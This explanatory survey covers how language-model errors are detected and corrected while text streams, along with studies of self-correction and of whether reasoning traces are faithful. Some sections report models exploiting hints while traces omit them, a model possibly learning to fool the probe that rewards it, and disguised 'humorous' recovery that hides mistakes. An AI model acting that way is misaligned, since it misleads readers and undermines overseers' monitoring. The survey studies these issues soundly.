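Once the whole text is written, discarding everything after the first error may waste a lot of correct text. *SERC* (2026) carries each correction through to the facts that depend on it, then rebuilds the text sentence by sentence. It gives the model the corrected facts and the sentences rebuilt so far, but not the original sentence, because the old wording could lead the model to repeat the error. In a chat, the model processes its earlier answers again at every turn, so correcting only the displayed text would leave "1887" in the prefix. *ACR* (2026) therefore rewrites false statements in the stored conversation.

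*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repairs on 916 finished answers that a detector had flagged: deleting a claim, rewriting it, and replacing it with text from the source. One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed the prison term too, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement sometimes went wrong. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu.

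Two automatic judges then looked for unsupported content in the repaired answers:

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still faulty, Qwen judge | Answers still faulty, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Substitute source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion removes the most errors but also the most content, and a system can score better on a metric that counts only unsupported claims by writing less. A third judge ranked the repairs in the same order. The percentages are unreliable because the judges found fault with most of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure fluency, so their results don't show which version readers would prefer.

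### Holding text back or changing it on the screen

A live system can hold each sentence back until it passes the check, or show it at once and change it if the check fails. If the system holds a sentence back, the reader waits for it to be both written and checked. At 100 tokens a second, writing a 25-token sentence takes 0.25 seconds. That speed is realistic for a small model; *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 9.8 milliseconds a token for Llama 3 8B.

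The total delay depends on whether the writer pauses during each check. If an answer has $M$ sentences, each of which takes $L$ seconds to write and $D$ to check, then formulas from *SentGuard* (2026), a system that screens text for unsafe content, amount to:

$$T_{\text{pausing}} = M(L+D) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{continuing}} = ML + (M-1)\max(0,\,D-L) + D$$

SentGuard's own check takes 36 milliseconds. A check that has to search for evidence takes longer, say one second. For ten sentences that all pass, the times in seconds are:

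| Arrangement | First text, 36 ms check | Last text, 36 ms check | First text, 1 s check | Last text, 1 s check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 2.54 | 2.54 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Writer pauses for each check | 0.29 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 12.50 |
| Writer continues during checks | 0.29 | 2.54 | 1.25 | 10.25 |

The top row is too favourable for fact-checking, because a complete answer contains more claims than one sentence. A writer that continues during the checks loses almost no time if they are fast, but if they are slow, the text appears at the checker's pace unless several checks can run at once. Even that pace may be acceptable, because someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about five seconds for a 20-word sentence, so after the first 1.25 seconds the checked text would stay ahead of the reader. Continuing saves time only if the checks pass, since a failure means discarding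 the sentences that followed.

Changing text after it is displayed avoids the initial wait, but a reader who has already moved on can easily miss the change. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), a paper on filters for forbidden content, treats every release of text as irreversible. By that standard, a checker fails if it finds an error even just after the text is released. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a translation system that both delays and replaces text. The system holds back the first 64 characters to check whether the model is repeating its instructions or leaving the source untranslated, then streams normally. If the check at the end fails, the system replaces the displayed text.

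A voice assistant can't replace a word the listener has already heard, so it can only hold text back before speaking it. A spoken correction such as "sorry, 1889" leaves the error in the conversation and makes the answer longer. In *RelayS2S* (2026), a fast model drafts the opening of a spoken reply, and a verifier decides whether the assistant should say it. If the verifier rejects the draft, the listener waits for a slower system to answer. Otherwise, the slower system continues from the words already spoken, including any mistake the verifier missed.

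### Correction as a commercial service

Microsoft announced a preview of a correction feature for its Azure cloud platform in September 2024, in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*. The feature is part of groundedness detection, a service that compares a model's text with documents the customer supplies. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a sentence gives the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, and the service returns it with the version changed to v2.2 to match the source. An application that streams its answers would have to hold back each sentence until the corrected one arrived, or replace it on the screen.

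In December 2025, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* still listed groundedness detection as a preview. In May 2026, the documentation stated that the service supported only English, was available only in some regions, and limited text length and the number of requests. The SuperWidget example illustrates the function but gives no error rate. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft promises closer agreement with the source documents, not accuracy. If a source document were outdated, the service would therefore insert an outdated version number. The Decoder also mentions a similar feature in Google's Vertex AI service, which uses Google Search to ground answers.

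### Errors that the checker misses or adds

A checker can correct only the errors it finds. The detector used by Mulakkayala and colleagues missed 203 of the 943 answers that contained a hallucination, so those never reached the repair stage. In the algebra tests, the software found a false equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. It checks each equation separately, so it can't detect that the model misread the problem or chose the wrong method. Even when the software found an error in a wrong answer, only 21% to 51% of those answers ended with the right result with the intervention.

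False alarms can do more damage when a checker corrects text than when it only warns, because its mistakes change the text. In a comparison with human annotations, the verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues used flagged 86% of the unsupported claims but also 27% of the others. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators marked as clean. Some of these edits may have removed errors the annotators overlooked, but many probably removed or changed sound claims.

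As with gated steering, whether correction improves an answer depends on how often the writer errs. Let $e$ be the share of claims that are wrong, $R$ the checker's recall and $F$ its false alarm rate. If repair fixes a share $r$ of the wrong claims it receives and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, correction reduces the number of errors only if

$$e\,R\,r > (1-e)\,F\,s$$

Whether a checker reduces errors overall depends on how often the writer is wrong. Suppose that, at the recall of 86% and false alarm rate of 27%, repair fixes half of the wrong claims the checker flags and spoils a tenth of the right claims it flags. In an answer with 100 claims, ten of them wrong, the system would fix about four and spoil two or three. If only three were wrong, it would fix about one and still spoil two or three. The break-even point is an error rate of about 6%, below which the system would add more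 errors than it removes.

A milder repair lowers $s$ and makes false alarms less harmful. The algebra checker flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's unaided answers, but only 38% were wrong, so many of the flagged answers must have ended correctly. Some of these contained real slips that the model later fixed. Others may have been false alarms, for example where an equation held only under that problem's assumptions. Accuracy still rose, probably because the software only makes the model redo a step, and a model that was right the first time can reach the same result again.

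## Correction by the model itself

A model can correct its own text without a second model, search engine or equation checker. It writes the correction as ordinary tokens, so the software doesn't have to change text already on the screen. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model might write: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. That was wrong. Work began in 1887, and the tower opened in 1889." Unlike a silent edit, this leaves a record of the error, so a reader who has already copied the first date can see that it was false and how the mistake arose.

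The correction also becomes part of the prefix. The wrong year is still there, but the next sentence contradicts it, so a later clause about the World's Fair can use 1889.

Self-correction depends on the model detecting its error. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session but had not corrected them in its original answers.

### The same error in two places

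*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models respond differently to an error in the user's message than to the same error in their own answer. In one example, the question of what 1 + 1 equals is followed by "The answer is 3." The model replied that the answer was 2 when this sentence was in the user's message, but stopped after it without correcting it when it was in the model's own answer. Since the question and the error are the same in both versions, a model that corrects only the user evidently has the knowledge to correct itself.

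The "blind spot" measures the gap between the two:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is 0 if it recovers equally well from errors in the user's message and errors in its own text, and 1 if it never recovers from its own. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own text, a blind spot of 0.57.

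Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems and 448 harder ones. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was similar (62.8%) for four of these models on logic puzzles and on tracking objects that changed hands.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. People who write example answers for a model usually write them without mistakes, so the model is rarely trained on text in which a mistake is made and then corrected. In five common training sets, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

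Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked even better, needed no training, and reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the school problems, the share of correct final answers rose from 18% to 80%, compared with 88% when the error was in the user's message.

Tsui also measured how activations differ between the two versions and shifted them toward the version with the error in the user's message. On the school problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. But moving the error to the user's message also lets the model start a new reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of starting again.

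### Recovering in the middle of a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a similar method in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or a multiplication to a division, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. The table shows how many school mathematics problems the models solved.

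| Model | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Silver and colleagues emphasize that even models without reasoning training sometimes recover, which suggests that such training strengthens an ability they already have, while Tsui focuses on how often these models fail. Their numbers are compatible, and both found that reasoning models recover far better. In Tsui's tests, the blind spot of reasoning models was small or even negative.

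Even a reasoning model's ability to recover can depend on the style of the text before it. When another model had written the opening, QwQ's success rate fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, while R1's hardly changed. Tsui found that Qwen3 models still had the blind spot when their reasoning mode was off. An operator who turns off reasoning to get faster answers may therefore lose much of the model's self-correction.

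Some recoveries were explicit. In one problem, overtime pay was 1.2 times the normal rate, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong pay, then pointed out that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and recalculated. Other corrections were implicit, with no clear acknowledgment of a mistake. An implicit correction is enough to reach the right final answer, but someone reading as the model writes may see two conflicting figures with no explanation.

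### Stated confidence and injected doubt

Adding "Wait" helps when the text before it is wrong, but a live system needs a signal for when to add it. The model could rate its own work as it writes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step of a mathematics problem, the model had to rate its confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solution but could not see these ratings, marked the first error in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. In a separate check against human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

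The models' confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting errors. At the step with the first error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more on 8.7% of Llama's errors and on fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. The ratings distinguished faulty steps from sound ones at the same position with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

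Theron then cut solutions off just after the first error and replaced the model's rating with either 95% or 10%. The model's instructions were to re-examine its work if the rating was below 50%. For comparison, Theron inserted the same ratings into sound solutions at similar points. The table shows the share of continuations that ended with the right answer.

| Model | Faulty step rated 95% | Faulty step rated 10% | Sound step rated 95% | Sound step rated 10% |
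|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

The low rating gave no hint of what was wrong, yet it led all four models to correct more errors. It also made them abandon sound work. Whether a warning helps overall depends on the share of warnings that are right. If a warning raises the success rate by $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ after a real error and lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ after a sound step, the break-even share is

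$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama, this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. It is 28% for Qwen, 81% for Mistral and about 21% for Phi-4. A detector whose warnings are right half the time would therefore help Qwen and Phi-4 but harm Llama and Mistral. The Phi-4 result is the least certain because it comes from only a few problems.

These results support having something outside the written text detect the error and the model repair it. The algebra checker of Elimelech and colleagues already works this way. Theron did not test larger models or reasoning models, and leaves open whether the four models register an error internally but fail to express it as a percentage.

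### Planted errors and real ones

All the success rates so far come from mathematics and logic, where a model can often find the error by reading or calculating again. In the overtime example, the correct rate was still in the prefix. A model that writes from memory that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 may have nothing in its prefix that contradicts the date, and would then have to recall the right year after recalling the wrong one.

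Many of the errors were also planted, and a planted error may be one that the model would never make itself. Tsui therefore collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message:

| Model | Own factual errors corrected | Own mathematical errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% of 76 | 6.4% of 172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% of 130 | 4.3% of 138 and 9.9% of 274 |

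The two figures for Llama's mathematical errors come from different sets of problems. These rates are very low even though the models received the errors as someone else's words. The samples are too small to show whether factual errors are harder to correct than mathematical ones. But when a model makes an error by itself, it often seems to lack the knowledge to correct it. Tsui therefore warns against treating the 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

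GPT-4's results in the snowballing experiments look inconsistent with this, but GPT-4 only had to identify a claim as wrong, while Tsui's models had to reach the right answer. A model may be able to retract a claim that it can't correct. For example, it may be able to reject 1887 as the year the tower opened without being able to give the right year.

### Maintain, retract or correct

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built this choice into a system for long factual answers. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Their system uses probes to detect errors in the text of Google's Gemma-3-12B, which they trained to repair them:

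1. The model writes an answer, and a first probe finds the entities, such as names, dates and numbers, by predicting for each token whether it belongs to the same entity as the token before.
2. A second probe reads the activations across each entity and estimates the probability that it is a hallucination. The system flags the entity if this is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model sees the flagged entity and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage that carries out the decision.
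4. During training, a third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Reinforcement learning makes repairs with high scores more likely.
5. In use, the system either inserts the repair into the answer, and the model continues from there, or stores it separately for the reader to consult later.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the model could keep the date 1887, retract it by writing "I'm not certain that the tower opened in 1887", or correct it by writing "It actually opened in 1889". A good retraction has to identify the doubtful claim, and a good correction also has to supply the right replacement without adding a new error.

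The training data came from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It extracted about 5 million entities from answers to LongFact++ prompts and checked each one twice with a web search. An average answer contained about 65 entities, of which about 15 were unsupported. The original Gemma model then had to respond to more than a million unsupported entities, and Gemini graded its corrections and retractions:

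| Gemma's choice before training | Share of unsupported entities | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.7% | 14.7% |
| Maintain | 39.5% | 0%, because the entity was unsupported |
| Retract | 12.8% | 69.4% |

By these figures, Gemma properly corrected or retracted only about 16% of its errors. It attempted correction almost four times as often as retraction, although its retractions were far more likely to succeed. As in Tsui's tests, the model usually couldn't supply the right fact even when the prompt showed where the suspected error was.

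The reward for a repair was the probe's score, multiplied by ratings for readability and specific content. Retractions are easier to get right, so a model trained only on this reward might learn to retract everything. The researchers therefore also pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

They used probes for the rewards mainly to save money. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

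The probes can also help select repairs after training. For each flagged entity, the system can generate 32 repairs, find the most common kind (such as correcting the date) and keep the repair of that kind with the highest probe score. For comparison, the researchers had the original model rate its own repairs in writing from 1 to 10. With 256 repairs to choose from, using the probes to select one succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using these ratings. This suggests that the activations contain information that is not reflected in the written ratings, and the confidence ratings in Theron's experiment may have the same limitation. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's grades, while the model received no such training for its ratings.

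### Where the 58% comes from

With 32 repairs to choose from and each chosen repair inserted into the text, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model writes fewer hallucinations to begin with | 10 |
| Repairs in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
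| Repairs resolve the hallucinations they address | 13 |

The largest part of the benefit came from visible repairs making later errors less likely, the reverse of snowballing. Most of this effect doesn't depend on the repair training. The original model had about 31% fewer hallucinations when it was used with the same probes and its own repairs were inserted into the text. The trained model had a similar reduction when the system stored the repairs separately.

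Prasad and colleagues think that visible repairs make the model more cautious, but they have not established the mechanism. The number of claims per answer fits this explanation, since it fell from 63.6 to 59.1 when repairs were inserted in the text, but only to 63.4 when they were kept outside it. Losing about 4.5 claims per answer would reduce the original 15 hallucinations by about 7% if those claims were a random selection, and by about 30% if all of them were false. Much of the benefit could therefore come from leaving out doubtful details, which makes an answer more reliable but less complete.

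The repairs themselves contributed less because many errors never reached them and many repairs failed. Suppose the original model would have written 100 hallucinations. The first two effects in the table leave 55, and the published rates imply that these divide as follows:

| Outcome | Share | Out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| The probes miss the error | 44% of all | about 24 |
| The model fixes it | 22% of those caught | about 7 |
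| The model retracts it | 36% of those caught | about 11 |
| The model mishandles it | 42% of those caught | about 13 |

The fixed and retracted errors make up 58% of those caught, which coincidentally matches the overall reduction of 58%. They total about 18, but the researchers credit the repairs with a net reduction of only 13, so some repairs probably caused new errors. About 15% of the flags were on correct claims, which would be five or six here, and repairs that made these claims wrong could explain the difference.

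The same rates imply that flags would interrupt the reader about five times in each long answer, and almost half of the remaining errors would still have no flag. Prasad and colleagues also report that, in rare cases, repeated or severe repairs made the rest of the text degenerate, because the prefix no longer resembled the text the model had learned to continue.

Training had little effect on other abilities. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than one point, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

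### Learning to satisfy the probe

A model trained on a probe's score may learn to raise the score without getting better at the task. In principle, it could change its activations so that the probe scores a false correction as if it were true. The training would then appear to work even though the corrections were still bad, and the probe would no longer be reliable for monitoring the model.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They fed the copy each repair that the model in training wrote, and the probes scored the copy's activations. Training couldn't change the copy, so the model could raise its score only by writing different text. The checks on readability and specific content were meant to stop it from writing nonsense that scored well.

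The researchers argue from their results that good repairs were easier for the model to learn than ways to fool the probes. During training, Gemini judged a growing share of the repairs successful, so the improvement was not limited to the probe scores. The probes also selected good repairs equally well from the activations of the trained model and of the frozen copy, which would be unlikely if training had taught the model to disguise its activations. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could change this.

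Even with a frozen copy, the model could still learn to write text that misleads the probe. For example, a precise and confident replacement date might score highly whether or not it is right. Gemini's grading should expose this, since Gemini can look the date up. But Gemini also provided the labels used to train the probes, with the same prompts and tools. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake, training could reward it, and the final evaluation would count the result as a success. The researchers checked labels by hand to guard against such errors, but using a different grader for the final test would give stronger evidence.

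### Visible and disguised repair

When a model detects an error, it can admit the mistake openly or move smoothly to the right answer. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these styles in a system for smartwatches and smart glasses. A tiny model on the device writes the first four to eight words, and a large model on a remote server continues the sentence. The device can show four words after 55 milliseconds, while the server alone takes from 0.2 to more than 5 seconds to begin an answer.

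The reader sees the opening at once and the system can't withdraw it, so a bad opening has the same effect as an error in streamed text. The large model corrected 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word ones. These figures don't include any errors it missed. Its task was easier than self-correction, because its instructions explained how to handle a faulty opening that another model had written.

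The researchers gave it three ways to recover. An explicit correction starts with the word "Correction:" and states the mistake. Natural recovery uses a bridging sentence of at most twelve words to turn towards the right answer. Humorous recovery treats the false start as a deliberate detour. For the Eiffel Tower, with wording invented here, they might look like this:

| Style | Text after "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" |
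|---|---|
| Explicit | Correction: it opened in 1889. |
| Natural, with an admission | …or rather, that's when work began. It opened in 1889. |
| Natural, without an admission | …is one way to begin the story, but the key date is 1889. |
| Humorous | …if you count the moment the first shovel arrived. The lifts took until 1889. |

Fifteen people each ranked the three styles for ten questions. They preferred natural recovery, then humour, then explicit correction. A smooth transition doesn't break up the answer, which matters on a watch or in speech. Cheng and colleagues found that answers opened by a tiny model could read as well as ordinary ones. In a separate comparison, participants preferred the combined answer 28% of the time and the large model's own answer 23% of the time, and saw no difference the rest of the time.

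A ranking of preferences doesn't measure whether people noticed the error or remembered the right fact. The version without an admission doesn't state that 1887 was wrong, so someone who skims the sentence may remember both dates or the wrong one. The humorous version is more misleading, because it presents a mistake as intentional. Neither version keeps the honest record that makes self-correction attractive. Cheng and colleagues consider explicit correction the best choice when the stakes are high or the information is critical.

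The study doesn't show whether readers would accept a correction that sounds natural and still acknowledges the error. The paper describes natural recovery in one place as not flagging the mistake and in another as acknowledging it naturally, so it is unclear which version the participants preferred. The second version in the table shows that a correction can both sound natural and acknowledge the error, since it reads smoothly, explains what 1887 refers to and gives the right opening date.

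## Whether a displayed reasoning trace shows how the answer was made

Prevention and correction both depend on the system's estimate of which words are wrong, and that estimate is often mistaken. False alarms then deprive the reader of correct answers or put new errors into the text. Advocates of explanation conclude that no detector is reliable enough to change text without the reader knowing. They prefer to show the grounds for a claim and let the reader judge.

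Readers can also use knowledge the system lacks. They may know the subject, have a document the model has never seen, or know that a rough date is enough for their purpose. If an explanation wrongly casts doubt on a correct sentence, they can still read the sentence.

Suppose the trace before the Eiffel Tower sentence reads "Work on the tower began in 1887, so it opened in 1887." A reader can spot the bad inference without a detector. But the trace explains the error only if the model got the year that way. If the model took the year from the user's question and wrote the reason to fit, the trace justifies the answer without showing what caused it. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

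### What developers show

Users of the leading commercial models usually can't read the full trace. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the full trace. Developers can request a summary, written by a different model, that can appear on screen before the answer begins. On newer Claude models the summary is off by default, which lets the answer start sooner. Several of these models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

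OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that its programming interface does not show the reasoning tokens, although customers pay for them. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes optional summaries of the model's raw thoughts. All three pages cover programming interfaces, so a chat app may show something different. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, return the full trace, and several of the experiments below use them.

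A summary of a faithful trace can still mislead. In the Eiffel Tower example, a summary such as "checked the tower's history" would be accurate but leave out the remark about the start of construction, the only detail that exposes the error.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers cannot read a model's computation directly and compare it with the trace, so they add something that could influence the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's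 length does not show that it is complete. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered each question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted the model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, and in those cases used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint.

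| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data label in the prompt gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

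The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most like ordinary conversation. A user gives this kind of hint by writing, "I think the tower opened in 1887, is that right?" If the model takes the year from the user but its trace discusses only the tower's history, the user may think the model confirmed the year independently.

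The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method accepted any trace with certain key phrases and sent only the doubtful ones to a panel of three models. It found acknowledgements in 82.6% of traces overall. For the professor hint, it found them in 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the stricter judge. Most of these traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half showed that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Even a bare mention is somewhat useful, because it lets a reader ask whether the opinion mattered.

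DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, in which case there would be no influence to acknowledge in the trace. Just moving the wrong answer to the top of the list produced 186 switches, so chance could matter most for the 650 switches in the first row.

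A reader who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. Young searched the traces and the answers for key words about the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Hiding the trace therefore removes most of the evidence that a hint influenced the answer, and whether a summary would preserve that evidence depends on how the summarizing model selects what to include.

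*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that puts the hint in the trace itself. The researchers inserted a passage telling the model to leave out an expected item, for instance to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name, and checked whether the model would disclose this reason. As the title indicates, the inserted text affected the answers, but the models did not report its influence. A user who later asks for the reason may therefore get a different one from that in the trace.

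### A description of a method the model did not use

The hint experiments mostly reveal omissions, but an account can also describe steps that never took place. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and found that its computation differed from the method it described. A model's training text contains many human explanations of arithmetic, so the model could give a schoolbook explanation however it computed the sum.

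Such an account is unfaithful, but a reader can still work through the schoolbook steps to check whether the sum is right. Tracing a computation takes a lot of work and covers one example at a time, so the case shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are.

### Planting an error in the trace

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked whether the written steps affect the answer at all. They began with problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In one example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. The continuation can go three ways:

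- **Bypass:** The model carries on as if nothing had changed and writes that she has 8 apples.
- **Repair:** The model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and recalculates.
- **Propagation:** The model accepts the altered step and writes that she has 12 apples.

The written step determined the answer if the error spreads to it, but not if the model bypasses the error. The main tests used Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 21,238 continuations on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

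| Questions | Accuracy with no planted error | Bypass | Repair | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often an error planted in the trace led to a wrong answer. The trace seems to have almost no effect on the answer on GSM8K, but the answer often depends on it on BIG-Bench Hard.

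The three rows alone don't prove that difficulty is the reason, because the planted errors also differed. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators on GSM8K, but on the other two sets they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They then ran the missing combinations. False statements on GSM8K propagated only 6.5% of the time, so both kinds of error rarely propagated on the school problems. Changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard propagated 64.5% of the time, 16 times as often as changed numbers on GSM8K. The size of the change hardly mattered. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

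The pattern also appears within MMLU, where every question has the same four-option format. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, a subject the model knew well, to 53.7% in questions on global facts. Errors planted early in the trace spread more often (33.5%) than errors planted late (22.5%), partly because more steps followed them.

Jia and Mu repeated the test on two more models. The table gives the share of planted errors that propagated.

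| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

All three sets were harder for Llama than for Gemma, and Llama followed more of the planted errors, which suggests that the effect depends on how hard a task is for the particular model. The reasoning model followed far fewer, probably because its training strengthened its tendency to check earlier steps. How often it followed them doesn't rise steadily with difficulty, but the researchers tested only its longer traces, which distorts the comparison between sets.

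### How firm the pattern is

The split between bypass and repair is unreliable. A language model sorted the continuations, and among the 15,336 that did not propagate the error, the share it labelled as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other far more often, and they found that the published figures count too many continuations as repairs. Propagation is a more reliable category because it requires a wrong final answer, and the two people agreed on it in every case.

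Even so, the propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample, human labels gave a rate of 24%, while the automatic labels, which sometimes misread correct answers as wrong, gave 44%. The benchmarks' ranking stays the same under the human labels, which gave 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. Some wrong answers on hard tasks may also result from the disruption itself rather than the altered step's content. However, Jia and Mu found that words from the planted error reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that bypassed the error.

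The result for easy problems is hard to reconcile with Silver and colleagues' experiment, in which Gemma 2 27B solved only 12% of school mathematics problems after a planted error. A language model wrote those errors, whereas Jia and Mu changed numbers by a fixed rule, which may have made some of the changes easier to ignore. If so, traces on easy problems may matter more than the 94.5% bypass figure suggests.

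All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the planted errors are ones no model would normally write. The experiment tests only whether the trace affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the network, which was the issue in the addition example. A model could bypass a planted error because its network solves the problem by the same steps it originally wrote down.

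### When a wrong step is worth finding

These results strengthen the case for using displayed traces as explanations. On hard tasks, where a model is more likely to be wrong and the reader needs more help, later steps often depend on the written ones, so a reader who finds a false step has good reason to doubt the answer. Critics argue that traces are stories written to accompany an answer the model reaches in some other way, but Jia and Mu's experiment suggests that this is mainly true of easy tasks.

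A faulty step in a reasoning trace doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. After an error was planted in the trace, 96% of answers on GSM8K were right, and even on BIG-Bench Hard 59% were. A reader who rejected every answer with a faulty step would therefore reject many correct ones. The reader also can't easily tell which tasks are hard for the model.

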